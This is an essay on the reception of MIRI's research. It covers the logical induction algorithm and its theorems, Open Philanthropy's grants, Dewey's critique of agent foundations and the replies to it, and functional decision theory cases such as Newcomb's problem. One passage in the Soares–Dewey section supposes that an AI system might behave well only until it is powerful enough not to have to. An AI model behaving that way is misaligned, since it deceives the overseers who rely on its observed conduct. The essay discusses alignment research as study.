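The algorithm lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting each program off when its time runs out. On day n it uses the first n traders on the list. It gives each trader a series of budgets, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any orders that could lose more than the budget. Then it adds all the orders together, multiplying those of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). The result is a single trader, the "trading firm", which can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, it could do so within some finite budget. The firm always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's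 position, and its other losses cannot exceed $2, so it would exploit the market too. The algorithm can therefore stop every trader on the list from exploiting the market by stopping the firm.

It does this by looking for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. With a single statement, the algorithm could start from any price, raise it if the firm would buy at that price, and lower it if the firm would sell. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the price, some price needs no further adjustment. Either the firm doesn't trade at that price, or the price is $1 and the firm is still buying, or it is $0 and the firm is still selling. Nobody profits by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1, or by giving shares away. With many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist for all of them at once.

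The exact prices may be impossible to write down, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough. With these prices, the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Its gains over all days add up to less than $1, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

Continuity also prevents a paradox involving a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the algorithm would have no workable price. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the prices get extremely close to 50 cents, and MIRI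 noted that no quick method can determine which are just above it and which are just below.

### A distant digit of pi

The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its value at (4, 4) in decimal. Let the nth statement be that the digit of pi at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7. Each statement is short, but checking it by computing the digit soon becomes hopeless as n grows.

Suppose the price of the nth statement was 15 cents on infinitely many days n. A trader could sell one share at that price, wait until the theorem prover had settled the digit, and then sell another. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader collects 15 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average, so after 1,000 settled shares it is about $50 ahead. Its possible losses along the way are limited because it never has more than one share outstanding and its average gain settles at 5 cents. It would therefore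 exploit the market. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, another trader could do the same by buying. Prices must approach 10 cents to prevent both kinds of exploitation.

The trader may have to wait an extremely long time between sales, but the criterion sets no deadline. The inductor already posts prices near 10 cents for statements about digits that the theorem prover will not reach for a very long time. If the prover ever settles one of these statements, its price goes to $0 or $1.

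The theorem applies only if the digits look random to every quick trader. If a trader uses any quick rule to pick out infinitely many of the statements, even a rule that refers to the prices, the proportion of true ones must approach one in ten. Nobody had proved that pi behaves like this. Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that it was a wide open problem whether pi is even normal in base 10, a property that implies all ten digits occur equally often in the long run. If a quick program could find a pattern in these digits, the prices would come to follow the pattern, and 10% would be the wrong answer.

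"Before anyone can compute it" also needs qualifying. The inductor is ahead of the theorem prover when time is counted in days, but it may do an enormous amount of computing each day. Computing a moderately distant digit directly might take less computation than running the inductor. Digits at Ackermann positions are a safer example because computing them probably takes more computation than the inductor does in a day.

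### What the theorems guarantee

The price of every statement settles in the long run. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever. The final prices are also coherent, meaning that theorems end at $1, statements the axioms refute end at $0, and the rest obey the laws of probability.

Most of the interest is in how the inductor prices statements before they are proved or disproved. Like the method in "Inductive Coherence", the inductor learns to give high prices to theorems that a quick program lists, long before their proofs appear, and it learns when exactly one of several statements must be true. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the first ability to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be right. In the long run, about 80% of the statements priced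 at 80 cents are true, provided that the proportion converges.

The results about the inductor's own prices were the closest to MIRI's other interests. The inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its current prices, and it trusts its future prices more than its current ones. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a high probability, it assigns the statement a high probability now. MIRI had been looking for something like this in its work on systems that must trust their successors. Gödel's theorem blocks a proof of full self-trust, but the inductor only needs to assign a high probability to its own reliability.

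All of this follows from one criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues listed twelve requirements that earlier writers had proposed for reasoning about mathematics. They designed the method to meet only two, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and then derived the other ten.

None of the theorems guarantees anything about the prices on a particular day. The criterion concerns only unlimited gains, so changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether they meet it. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* also includes a proof that no program can take a theorem and calculate the day after which its price will stay above, say, 99 cents. If such a program existed, one could use it to decide whether any given statement was provable, by waiting until that day and checking the price, and logicians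 have long known that no program can decide this.

The algorithm has no definite running time, because the time depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. MIRI's researchers called the running time "abysmal". If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a 1,000-bit program, or about 125 characters of code, comes after some 10^301 others and cannot place an order until about day 10^301. Until at least then, the inductor may miss any pattern that only such programs can exploit. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

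### Whether the 2016 objections still apply

Reviewers of MIRI's earlier papers on logical uncertainty had complained that the results were purely asymptotic and the algorithms hopelessly slow. Both complaints also apply to *Logical Induction*, which would not have satisfied a reviewer who wanted to know how good an estimate would be by a deadline. MIRI's researchers did not dispute these limitations and described their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". As Soares did for the earlier papers, they compared it with Solomonoff's uncomputable theory rather than with practical algorithms.

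Other complaints were now much weaker. One reviewer had seen no reason why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to ask for. Logical induction requires that prices be hard to exploit, a much more natural requirement with a long history in probability theory, and its other properties follow from that. Another reviewer had wanted examples in which the new method succeeds and older ones fail, and the digits of pi provide one. An adviser had objected that the delays paper assumed a pool containing an ideal forecaster. Logical induction does not need one, because a trader can improve the prices by spotting a single inconsistency. It also handles the sequences of coin flips on which weighted averages of forecasters failed.

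The case that logical induction mattered for safety was stronger than before but still indirect. MIRI's researchers argued that engineers could build reliable systems more easily if they could relate their shortcuts to a theoretical method known to behave well. They cited a 2013 technique for training neural networks, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling had derived as an approximation to Bayesian inference. The technique shows that a theoretical ideal can guide practice, but Bayesian inference already had many workable approximations and logical induction had none.

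MIRI's announcement also suggested that logical induction could lead to new "ensemble methods", which combine the predictions of many models, and claimed that Solomonoff's theory had given rise to the existing ones. *Logical Induction* similarly notes that the basic pattern of Solomonoff's theory, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones, is common in statistics and machine learning. A shared pattern does not show that the theory produced those methods, so it is weak evidence that logical induction will lead to new ones.

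Another of MIRI's examples was an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. If a person plays a losing move at chess, the system should not conclude that the person wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences, and a logical inductor is such a model. But an inductor's mistakes may not resemble a person's, and engineers can allow for mistakes more easily by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the better option.

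Logical induction also left open the decision theory problem that MIRI cared about most, which was how to determine what would follow if a program gave an output it doesn't actually give. Once a proof rules out an output, the probability assigned to it goes to zero, and the theorems no longer guarantee sensible answers about what would have happened. MIRI researchers reported in 2016, though, that agents built on logical inductors sometimes learned sensible beliefs about their own actions. This was progress for readers who shared MIRI's view that safe AI first needs a theory of reasoning, but it gave other readers little reason to adopt that view.

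### The anonymous review and the second grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, up from $500,000 in 2016. It attributed the increase largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher and to its other grants for AI safety. It had made several more of these by 2017, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

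Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that the person was interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine-learning community generally, regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also struggled to judge the quality of that work, so the reviewer provided an expert assessment that its own staff could not.

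The review changed Open Philanthropy's opinion less than the size of the grant suggests. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, because it was so different from other work on AI safety. A funder can expect research to fail and still pay for it, since a small chance of a very large benefit may be worth the money. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab because of one such review. It also gave weight to MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its history of work on the subject and the similarity of their values.

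The review shows that at least one highly regarded machine-learning researcher admired the result, but it is little evidence of how common that opinion was. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked, and the reviewer already cared about AI safety. Open Philanthropy also did not give the reviewer's reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the praise was for the mathematics, its likely usefulness for safety, or both.

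### Mathematicians and Scott Aaronson

The most detailed public discussion among mathematicians took place at the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Qiaochu Yuan introduced the paper there a week after MIRI released it. He was "excited about this circle of ideas" and hoped that mathematicians would pay it more attention. He speculated that it might explain the role of informal probabilistic arguments in mathematics, such as the argument that there are probably no Fermat primes beyond the known ones.

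The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was disappointed that the method could not be directed at a chosen question. He thought the most interesting issue was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and that analogy was central to it. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating a function as if it were an ordinary polynomial, long before anyone could justify the step.

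Corfield also gave a small example of learning from a logical fact. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this test. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway, confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Ordinary accounts of evidence have trouble with such cases because nobody has observed anything new about the world. *Logical Induction* lists a similar problem, how old evidence can support a new theory, among those it solves only in a weak sense.

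The mathematician Michael Shulman asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies. Benson-Tilsen replied that it could if a quick program can list two series of hard statements whose members are usually true or false together. The algorithm's prices for one series would then come to reflect its prices for the other. Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some procedure, a quick trader could presumably bet on the results, which would make the inductor's prices at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This argument depends on the assumption that a polynomial-time program can imitate mathematical insight.

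Two well-known mathematicians also commented, but neither assessed the theorem. Terence Tao pointed to a different idea, Boaz Barak's Bayesian version of complexity theory, and noted that it lacked a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended the economic literature on bounded rationality, which accounts for the time and computation that reasoning takes. Soares answered that he was hopeful logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. The discussion shows that mathematicians found the subject worth their time, but less of it assesses the result itself. Shulman wrote at one point that he had read nothing about how the algorithm worked.

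A MIRI researcher reported in 2016 that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, had received the paper well. Aaronson had argued that computational complexity matters to philosophy, and Garrabrant and colleagues cited him in support of their approach. His published comments on MIRI are less favorable, though they concern its work in general. He told Filan (2023), in an interview during a year at OpenAI, that MIRI's research had long seemed to him "almost a form of theology". He did not mean this as an insult, since he thought that quality came with trying to imagine a being far more intelligent than oneself.

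Aaronson's main complaint was that alignment research had gone decades without either a clear mathematical theory or experiments. He thought that a science needs at least one of these, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. He advised researchers who have neither to break off a small piece of the problem for which they do have a theory or data. Logical induction arguably fits this advice, since it has an exact definition and theorems that others can check. Aaronson could therefore have admired it without contradicting his view that MIRI had made little progress on alignment. He later joined the field because systems such as GPT had made it possible to learn from experience.

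### A forecast that nobody can easily check

The same MIRI researcher publicly forecast how the paper would be received. One prediction compared logical induction with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, which adds decision-making to Solomonoff's induction. The researcher gave a 70% probability that, among machine-learning researchers who find AIXI useful and spend a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The researcher also expected about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian reasoning and Gödel's theorem to find logical induction quite interesting after a similar effort, but was very unsure of the number.

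To check the first forecast, someone would have to persuade a fair sample of machine-learning researchers who value AIXI to spend two hours on the paper, and then ask them to compare the two theories. Citation counts could not settle it, because they also reflect people who never read the paper and don't show how interesting the citing authors found it. The comments at the n-Category Café came from volunteers, few of them in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's reviewer is one person, whose opinion of AIXI is unknown.

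The forecast still shows what MIRI expected. It would have come true even if 60% of this sympathetic group had found logical induction less than a third as interesting as AIXI. The researcher also thought that people in machine learning who saw no use for Solomonoff's theory would probably see no use for logical induction either. So MIRI did not expect to win over the field as a whole.

### Publication and later work

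MIRI released the full version of *Logical Induction*, well over a hundred pages long, as a preprint, and MIRI's website still describes it that way. The team also posted it on September 21, 2016 to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, where complexity theorists share new results. A shorter version appeared in 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The audience was suitable, but the conference was not one of the main ones in machine learning. The short version omits the proofs and refers readers to the preprint for them, so its acceptance is only weak evidence that referees checked the mathematics.

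Some machine-learning researchers studied *Logical Induction*. In February 2018 Adrià Garriga Alonso of the University of Cambridge gave a 90-minute session on the paper in the university's engineering department. The session was part of a series called Engineering Safe AI, so its audience was probably already interested in AI safety.

Alignment researchers continued to examine the criterion, partly in online discussions. They pointed out a precursor in defensive forecasting, a technique from learning theory that also uses continuity to find forecasts that a bettor cannot profit against. The central step of the algorithm is therefore closer to existing machine-learning theory than MIRI's comparison with Solomonoff suggests.

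They also found that the inductor's final, perfectly coherent prices would fail the criterion if someone posted them from the first day. A trader could stake $1 on a statement that the axioms leave undecided, then keep staking the winnings on other such statements. The trader can never lose more than $1, and no proof ever rules out the world in which it wins every bet, so its possible gains have no limit. A working inductor avoids this by moving its prices against the trader. One researcher who had worked on the theory considered the result puzzling but not damaging. The researcher recalled a proof that a weaker criterion, which fixed prices can satisfy, allows no additional methods if they must work with every theorem prover.

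## What the shortage of advocates among AI researchers shows

The machine-learning researcher who praised logical induction was unusual. In 2017, before Open Philanthropy made its larger grant, Daniel Dewey published an assessment that treated the scarcity of such admirers as a point against agent foundations. The assessment covered only the program's core problems. Dewey expected some of his judgments to prove wrong, and he published an imperfect version so that people outside a small group of colleagues could respond, as Soares, Christiano and others did.

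### Dewey's argument and his numbers

Dewey began with the best version he could write of MIRI's argument that designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor ones could lead to catastrophe. He saw this as a case for basic science, which often reveals important truths nobody could have predicted. He agreed with much of the argument, including most of MIRI's complaints about existing theories of ideal reasoning.

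Dewey thought that good basic science of AI should win over a reasonable number of outside AI researchers, even if its style was unfamiliar to them, and that work that applies to systems like today's should interest them considerably more. Agent foundations had won few strong advocates, even among researchers who, in his opinion, thought carefully about AI risk and would have welcomed promising work on it. He concluded that the research was less likely to be good basic science and less likely to apply to systems like today's. He admitted that he didn't know how many advocates would change his mind, since it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

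Dewey supposed that agent foundations research had matured and that relatively little other alignment research had been done. On those assumptions, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first became possible. When he allowed for other alignment research, the figure fell to about 10%, which he thought was the one that mattered for decisions. Both figures assume that the research matures, so neither is the probability that MIRI would succeed. He would have given lower figures if MIRI's staff had not been so much more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

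The shortage of advocates probably accounts for only a small part of this pessimism. Dewey put the chance that agent foundations would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%, mainly for other reasons. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also worried that engineers might find such a theory impractical to approximate, or that it might describe a neural network correctly without helping anyone see how it could fail.

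Researchers' opinions also had some influence on the 25% figure, because Dewey relied partly on conversations with them when he judged that connecting such theories to modern systems would be extremely difficult. Since he used related evidence twice, it is hard to say exactly how much the lack of advocates changed his mind.

### Whether MIRI's manner explains the disinterest

Researchers may have ignored agent foundations for reasons unrelated to its quality. MIRI worked outside universities, and its staff wrote about their research and motives very differently from most academics. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the lack of interest. The subject was another obstacle. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

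Dewey doubted that social obstacles were the whole explanation. As far as he could tell, the 2016 reviewers had described the papers' questions, conclusions and relation to AI risk accurately, and some had found Fallenstein and Kumar's paper new and impressive. He would have expected less accurate and more dismissive reviews if they had been reacting to MIRI's manner. He was only moderately confident about the outside reviewers because he had dealt with them little. He was more confident about Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, who understood why alignment mattered and had discussed the research with him at length. Their assessment was probably his most important evidence.

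The reviews suggest that people who read MIRI's papers could judge them fairly, but the reviews don't show why so few other researchers read the papers. A fair reader also might not become an advocate, since an academic could admire Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and still see no career in continuing the work.

Dewey also pointed out that other topics MIRI had proposed, such as systems that accept correction, did attract academic researchers. This is his best evidence. MIRI's reputation and style were much the same whatever the topic, so dislike of MIRI cannot easily explain why researchers took up some of its topics and neglected others. But the topics also differ in how well they suit ordinary machine learning. A researcher can train a small system to accept correction, measure how well it does and submit the results to a conference. Logical uncertainty offered few experiments of that kind,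 so the field's incentives could still account for much of the difference.

A commenter who had spent four years in machine learning thought the field's response was not very informative, because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". If that is right, nobody can infer much from the silence of most AI researchers, and Dewey's argument rests mostly on the dozen people Open Philanthropy asked to read the papers.

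Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had also worked on decision theory, worried that the advisers' leaning toward machine learning had biased them. Dai noted that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly skeptical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and later moved toward machine learning. Dai then named eight contributors to an online forum on agent foundations, three of whom had since joined MIRI. All eight would have brought the opposite bias, since they had chosen to work on the research. Nearly everyone who knew the work well had already decided whether it was worth pursuing, so Open Philanthropy could hardly have found a panel that was both expert and neutral.

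### Soares on theory before applications

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary of MIRI's case but restated the premise about minor mistakes. He was concerned that small decisions early in a design can make a system extremely hard to align, though he did not think that advanced AI would need to be free of bugs or proven safe. He compared such decisions to one that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, when they chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

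Soares also expected most failures to be less dramatic than Dewey's summary suggested. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working at all. Another likely result was that developers would see that the system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Dewey found this point particularly helpful. MIRI's position is more plausible if it doesn't require every small error to end in disaster, but less dramatic failures also give engineers more opportunities to learn, which Dewey was counting on. He thought that if a lack of basic theory did cause many unforeseen problems, some would probably appear in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers concerned about alignment could then see that they needed the theory. He accepted that some failures would give no such warning, because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer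 had to.

Soares said AIXI had found so little practical use because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers already had, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and searching through possible moves. His better examples of useful theory were the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help machine learning much as Bayes's work had. Dewey replied that he was still thinking about this. Soares had picked these examples knowing they had succeeded, and they don't show that MIRI had found similarly useful theory.

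Another commenter suggested a more modest role for agent foundations, by comparison with software in which several processes change the same data. Such processes can easily overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Designers can use temporal logic to state precisely what should happen, such as that a process requesting a resource will eventually get it. This doesn't help with speed or appearance, but it makes one part of the design much easier to get right. A mature theory of agents might do the same for part of an AI system. Dewey called the comparison interesting. It avoids his objection to complete theories, but programmers had already run into the failures that temporal logic addresses, while MIRI was mostly trying to anticipate failures that nobody had yet seen.

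Dewey thought researchers could test some of this without waiting for advanced AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, has to estimate the result of a search it cannot finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. He suggested using MIRI's theory to understand how such systems could fail. If this had worked, it would have been better evidence than any number of advocates. He had written that his confidence was most likely to rise through attempts to apply such theories to real systems.

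### A rival approach with fewer critics

Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% because he thought Christiano's work offered a better alternative. In this approach, engineers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn to check with people when it was unsure whether they would approve. Dewey thought this approach suited existing machine learning and didn't require researchers to notice and solve every important problem in advance. He was about 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than agent foundations. But he thought learned reasoning might be harder to align in very powerful systems, and that parts of MIRI's program, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary.

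Dai agreed that Christiano's approach was among the most promising available but suspected that it looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized it. Dai estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Critics might each have found one tolerable objection without knowing how many others there were. Dai's main objection was that if human overseers reject a dangerous but effective technique, their AI may fall behind one whose builders allow it.

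Christiano answered that his proposal was easier to criticize because it was more concrete and he was already writing code for it. He expected many of its problems to arise for MIRI as well, since a logical inductor could be unreliable in much the same way as a neural network. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the advisers, asked whether Dai's complaint didn't also apply in the other direction, because Christiano had written far less in defense of his approach than MIRI had of its own. Dai replied that this was a reason to postpone judgment. Dewey thought the complaint had some merit but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid. After all his conversations with MIRI, he had not managed to write a more detailed case for agent foundations that he found persuasive.

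Dai's point weakens the comparison between the two approaches, and therefore the case for lowering the estimate from 20% to 10%. It doesn't affect the 20%, because that estimate was already based on the assumption that little other alignment research would be done. MIRI's staff rejected the comparison for a different reason. Christiano had given his own approach roughly even odds of working and described MIRI's view of whether it would work as "obviously not". Someone who agreed with MIRI would have had no reason to lower the estimate.

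### What incentives do to the evidence

A lack of advocates is stronger evidence against a program if a valuable program would probably have had many. Suppose that someone gives a program a 25% chance of being valuable and thinks that a program without value would have few advocates 95% of the time. If a valuable program would have few advocates only 30% of the time, finding few should lower the estimate from 25% to about 10%. If academic incentives would leave even a valuable program with few advocates 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 22%. Dewey did not calculate this way, and his 25% and 20% do not measure quite the same thing, but a drop of that size suggests that he treated the lack of advocates as fairly weak evidence.

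Incentives affect his two premises differently. A researcher who used logical induction to improve a real system could have published the result and gained credit for it, whatever they thought of MIRI, so the lack of interest is reasonably good evidence that the theory did not apply to the systems of the time. But incentives discouraged work on basic science that might take decades to prove useful, because a researcher who took it up would have had few colleagues to judge it and few places to publish. The lack of interest is therefore much weaker evidence about whether the theory had value as basic science, which was the kind of value MIRI mainly claimed.

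AI researchers have neglected good ideas before. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened*, reproduces a recollection by Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1997 to 2002. Saurous's laboratory more or less explicitly dismissed neural networks as the way forward. Its members had seen Yann LeCun's impressive results but failed whenever they tried to reproduce them, so they preferred methods that were easier to train and had better theory behind them. Capable researchers can therefore be wrong about a whole approach for partly practical reasons. But neural networks still had committed advocates in the field with results to show, including LeCun, and Dewey was looking for a few such advocates rather than majority support.

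Ngo, who now works on agent foundations and acknowledges an interest in the matter, accuses Dewey of deferring to researchers who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. He thinks MIRI's early recognition of the danger was strong evidence that it understood the danger deeply. The accusation is only partly fair, because Dewey gave most weight to advisers who did take the risk seriously, and he counted MIRI's record in its favor. Foreseeing a problem is also weak evidence that one can solve it with a particular kind of mathematics. Even a commenter on Ngo's essay who had contributed an early result to agent foundations, and who called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy", saw little connection between it and aligning the systems that companies are building now.

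Later events have also weakened Dewey's case for hope. He wrote that much of his confidence in agent foundations came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. Ngo accepts that developers have since come much closer to AI with general, human-like abilities without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He still thinks alignment needs a deeper theory, but by Dewey's reasoning, agent foundations should now be less likely to apply to the first advanced systems.

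### Building a field with unpopular research

Another reason Dewey cared about popularity was that he expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Research that few AI researchers wanted to do would recruit fewer of them. A grant for agent foundations would therefore have done less to build the field than a grant for work they liked, even if agent foundations was excellent and they had ignored it out of prejudice. Dewey added that the research also had to be among the most promising available.

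Ngo's complaint about deference is stronger here, since a funder who wants to attract unconvinced researchers has to consider what appeals to them. Deference can also be self-fulfilling, because if unpopular research gets little money, fewer people work on it and fewer outsiders come across it, so it stays unpopular. By Ngo's figures, university groups received almost $10 million in 2017 and OpenAI $30 million, far more than MIRI's grant that year. He argues that this imbalance made MIRI a small part of a field it had founded.

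Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some agent foundations research. Other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so if it proved important, an early funder would have made a large difference. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, whereas other grants for AI safety took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. He wanted enough of the research to continue that people could learn whether it applied to advanced AI, and that other AI researchers could encounter it and perhaps become advocates.

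Dewey thought that MIRI was already about the right size for this work and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. One commenter objected that even a 10% chance of being decisive would justify employing everyone available. The commenter left out the condition that the research first reach maturity, and ignored what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere, which was the comparison Dewey was trying to make.

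## Decision theory: the response of philosophers and of AI researchers

Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet far fewer professional philosophers had taken it up than he would have expected. He blamed social dynamics and communication difficulties. If he was right, machine-learning researchers might have neglected the rest of agent foundations for equally bad reasons, and Dewey thought this was the most convincing argument against reading much into their lack of interest. It did not persuade him, because his opinion of the decision theory came mostly from a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and he had no such evaluations of the rest of the program. He had also seen no good objections to the decision theory. Philosophers have since published detailed objections, so his explanation can now be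 tested.

### Newcomb's problem and the termite letter

Philosophers have two standard theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes MIRI's alternative, functional decision theory, under which she should choose the output of her decision algorithm that has the best effects everywhere that algorithm runs.

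The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can see $1,000 in a transparent box, A, and may take either an opaque box, B, alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left, after putting $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take B alone, and nothing if it was that she would take both.

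A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, reasoning that the money is already in place. If p is the chance that B is full, taking B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An evidential decision theorist takes only B, because she works out the chance separately for each choice. B is full for 99% of the people who take it alone, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. It is full for only 1% of those who take both, so taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

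Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach the same two figures by a different argument. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. So when the agent imagines her decision procedure producing a different choice, she should also imagine a different prediction, and she can do this without believing that her choice sends a signal back in time. Taking one box would have the higher average payoff even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time.

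Functional and evidential decision theory recommend different actions in a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives and explains this. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites and refusing would be proof that it does.

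But paying does not change whether the house has termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. Homeowners who would pay lose $1,000,000 if they have termites and $1,000 if they don't, an average of $10,990. Those who would refuse get the letter only when they have termites, and lose $10,000 on average. A functional decision theorist refuses because her algorithm affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested, and a causal decision theorist also refuses.

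Functional decision theory differs from causal and evidential decision theory when the agent can already see what the predictor did. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in box B only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential theorists who see two full boxes take both, since they can see that the million is there. A functional theorist still leaves the $1,000, because people whose algorithm takes both boxes almost never find B full.

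She treats blackmail the same way. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000, and makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. People who would pay always lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer wrongly predicts that they will pay, so refusing is the better policy if that happens less than one time in a thousand. A functional theorist who knows this refuses even after receiving the threat.

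| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

### One paper accepted, another rejected

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the first published paper on the theory, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at a university. When MIRI announced the paper in 2017, its abstract described the counterexamples to both older theories as "fatal", a word the published abstract omits.

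In one of the new counterexamples in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death has promised to meet a traveler tomorrow. Death has already predicted perfectly where she will be, and she survives only if she is somewhere else. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Survival in either city is worth $1,000 and death there is worth nothing. Surviving on Olympus loses her $1, the cost of the climb, but dying there lets her talk with the gods, which is worth $500 after expenses. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain. A causal decision theorist therefore goes to a city, where she dies and gets nothing, while a functional decision theorist expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs Olympus and gets the $500.

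Yudkowsky and Soares also submitted their longer account to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after two rounds of review. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but he thought the editors' decision to reject the paper was understandable. He wrote that a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clear, be correctly placed in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his opinion, this paper met only the first requirement.

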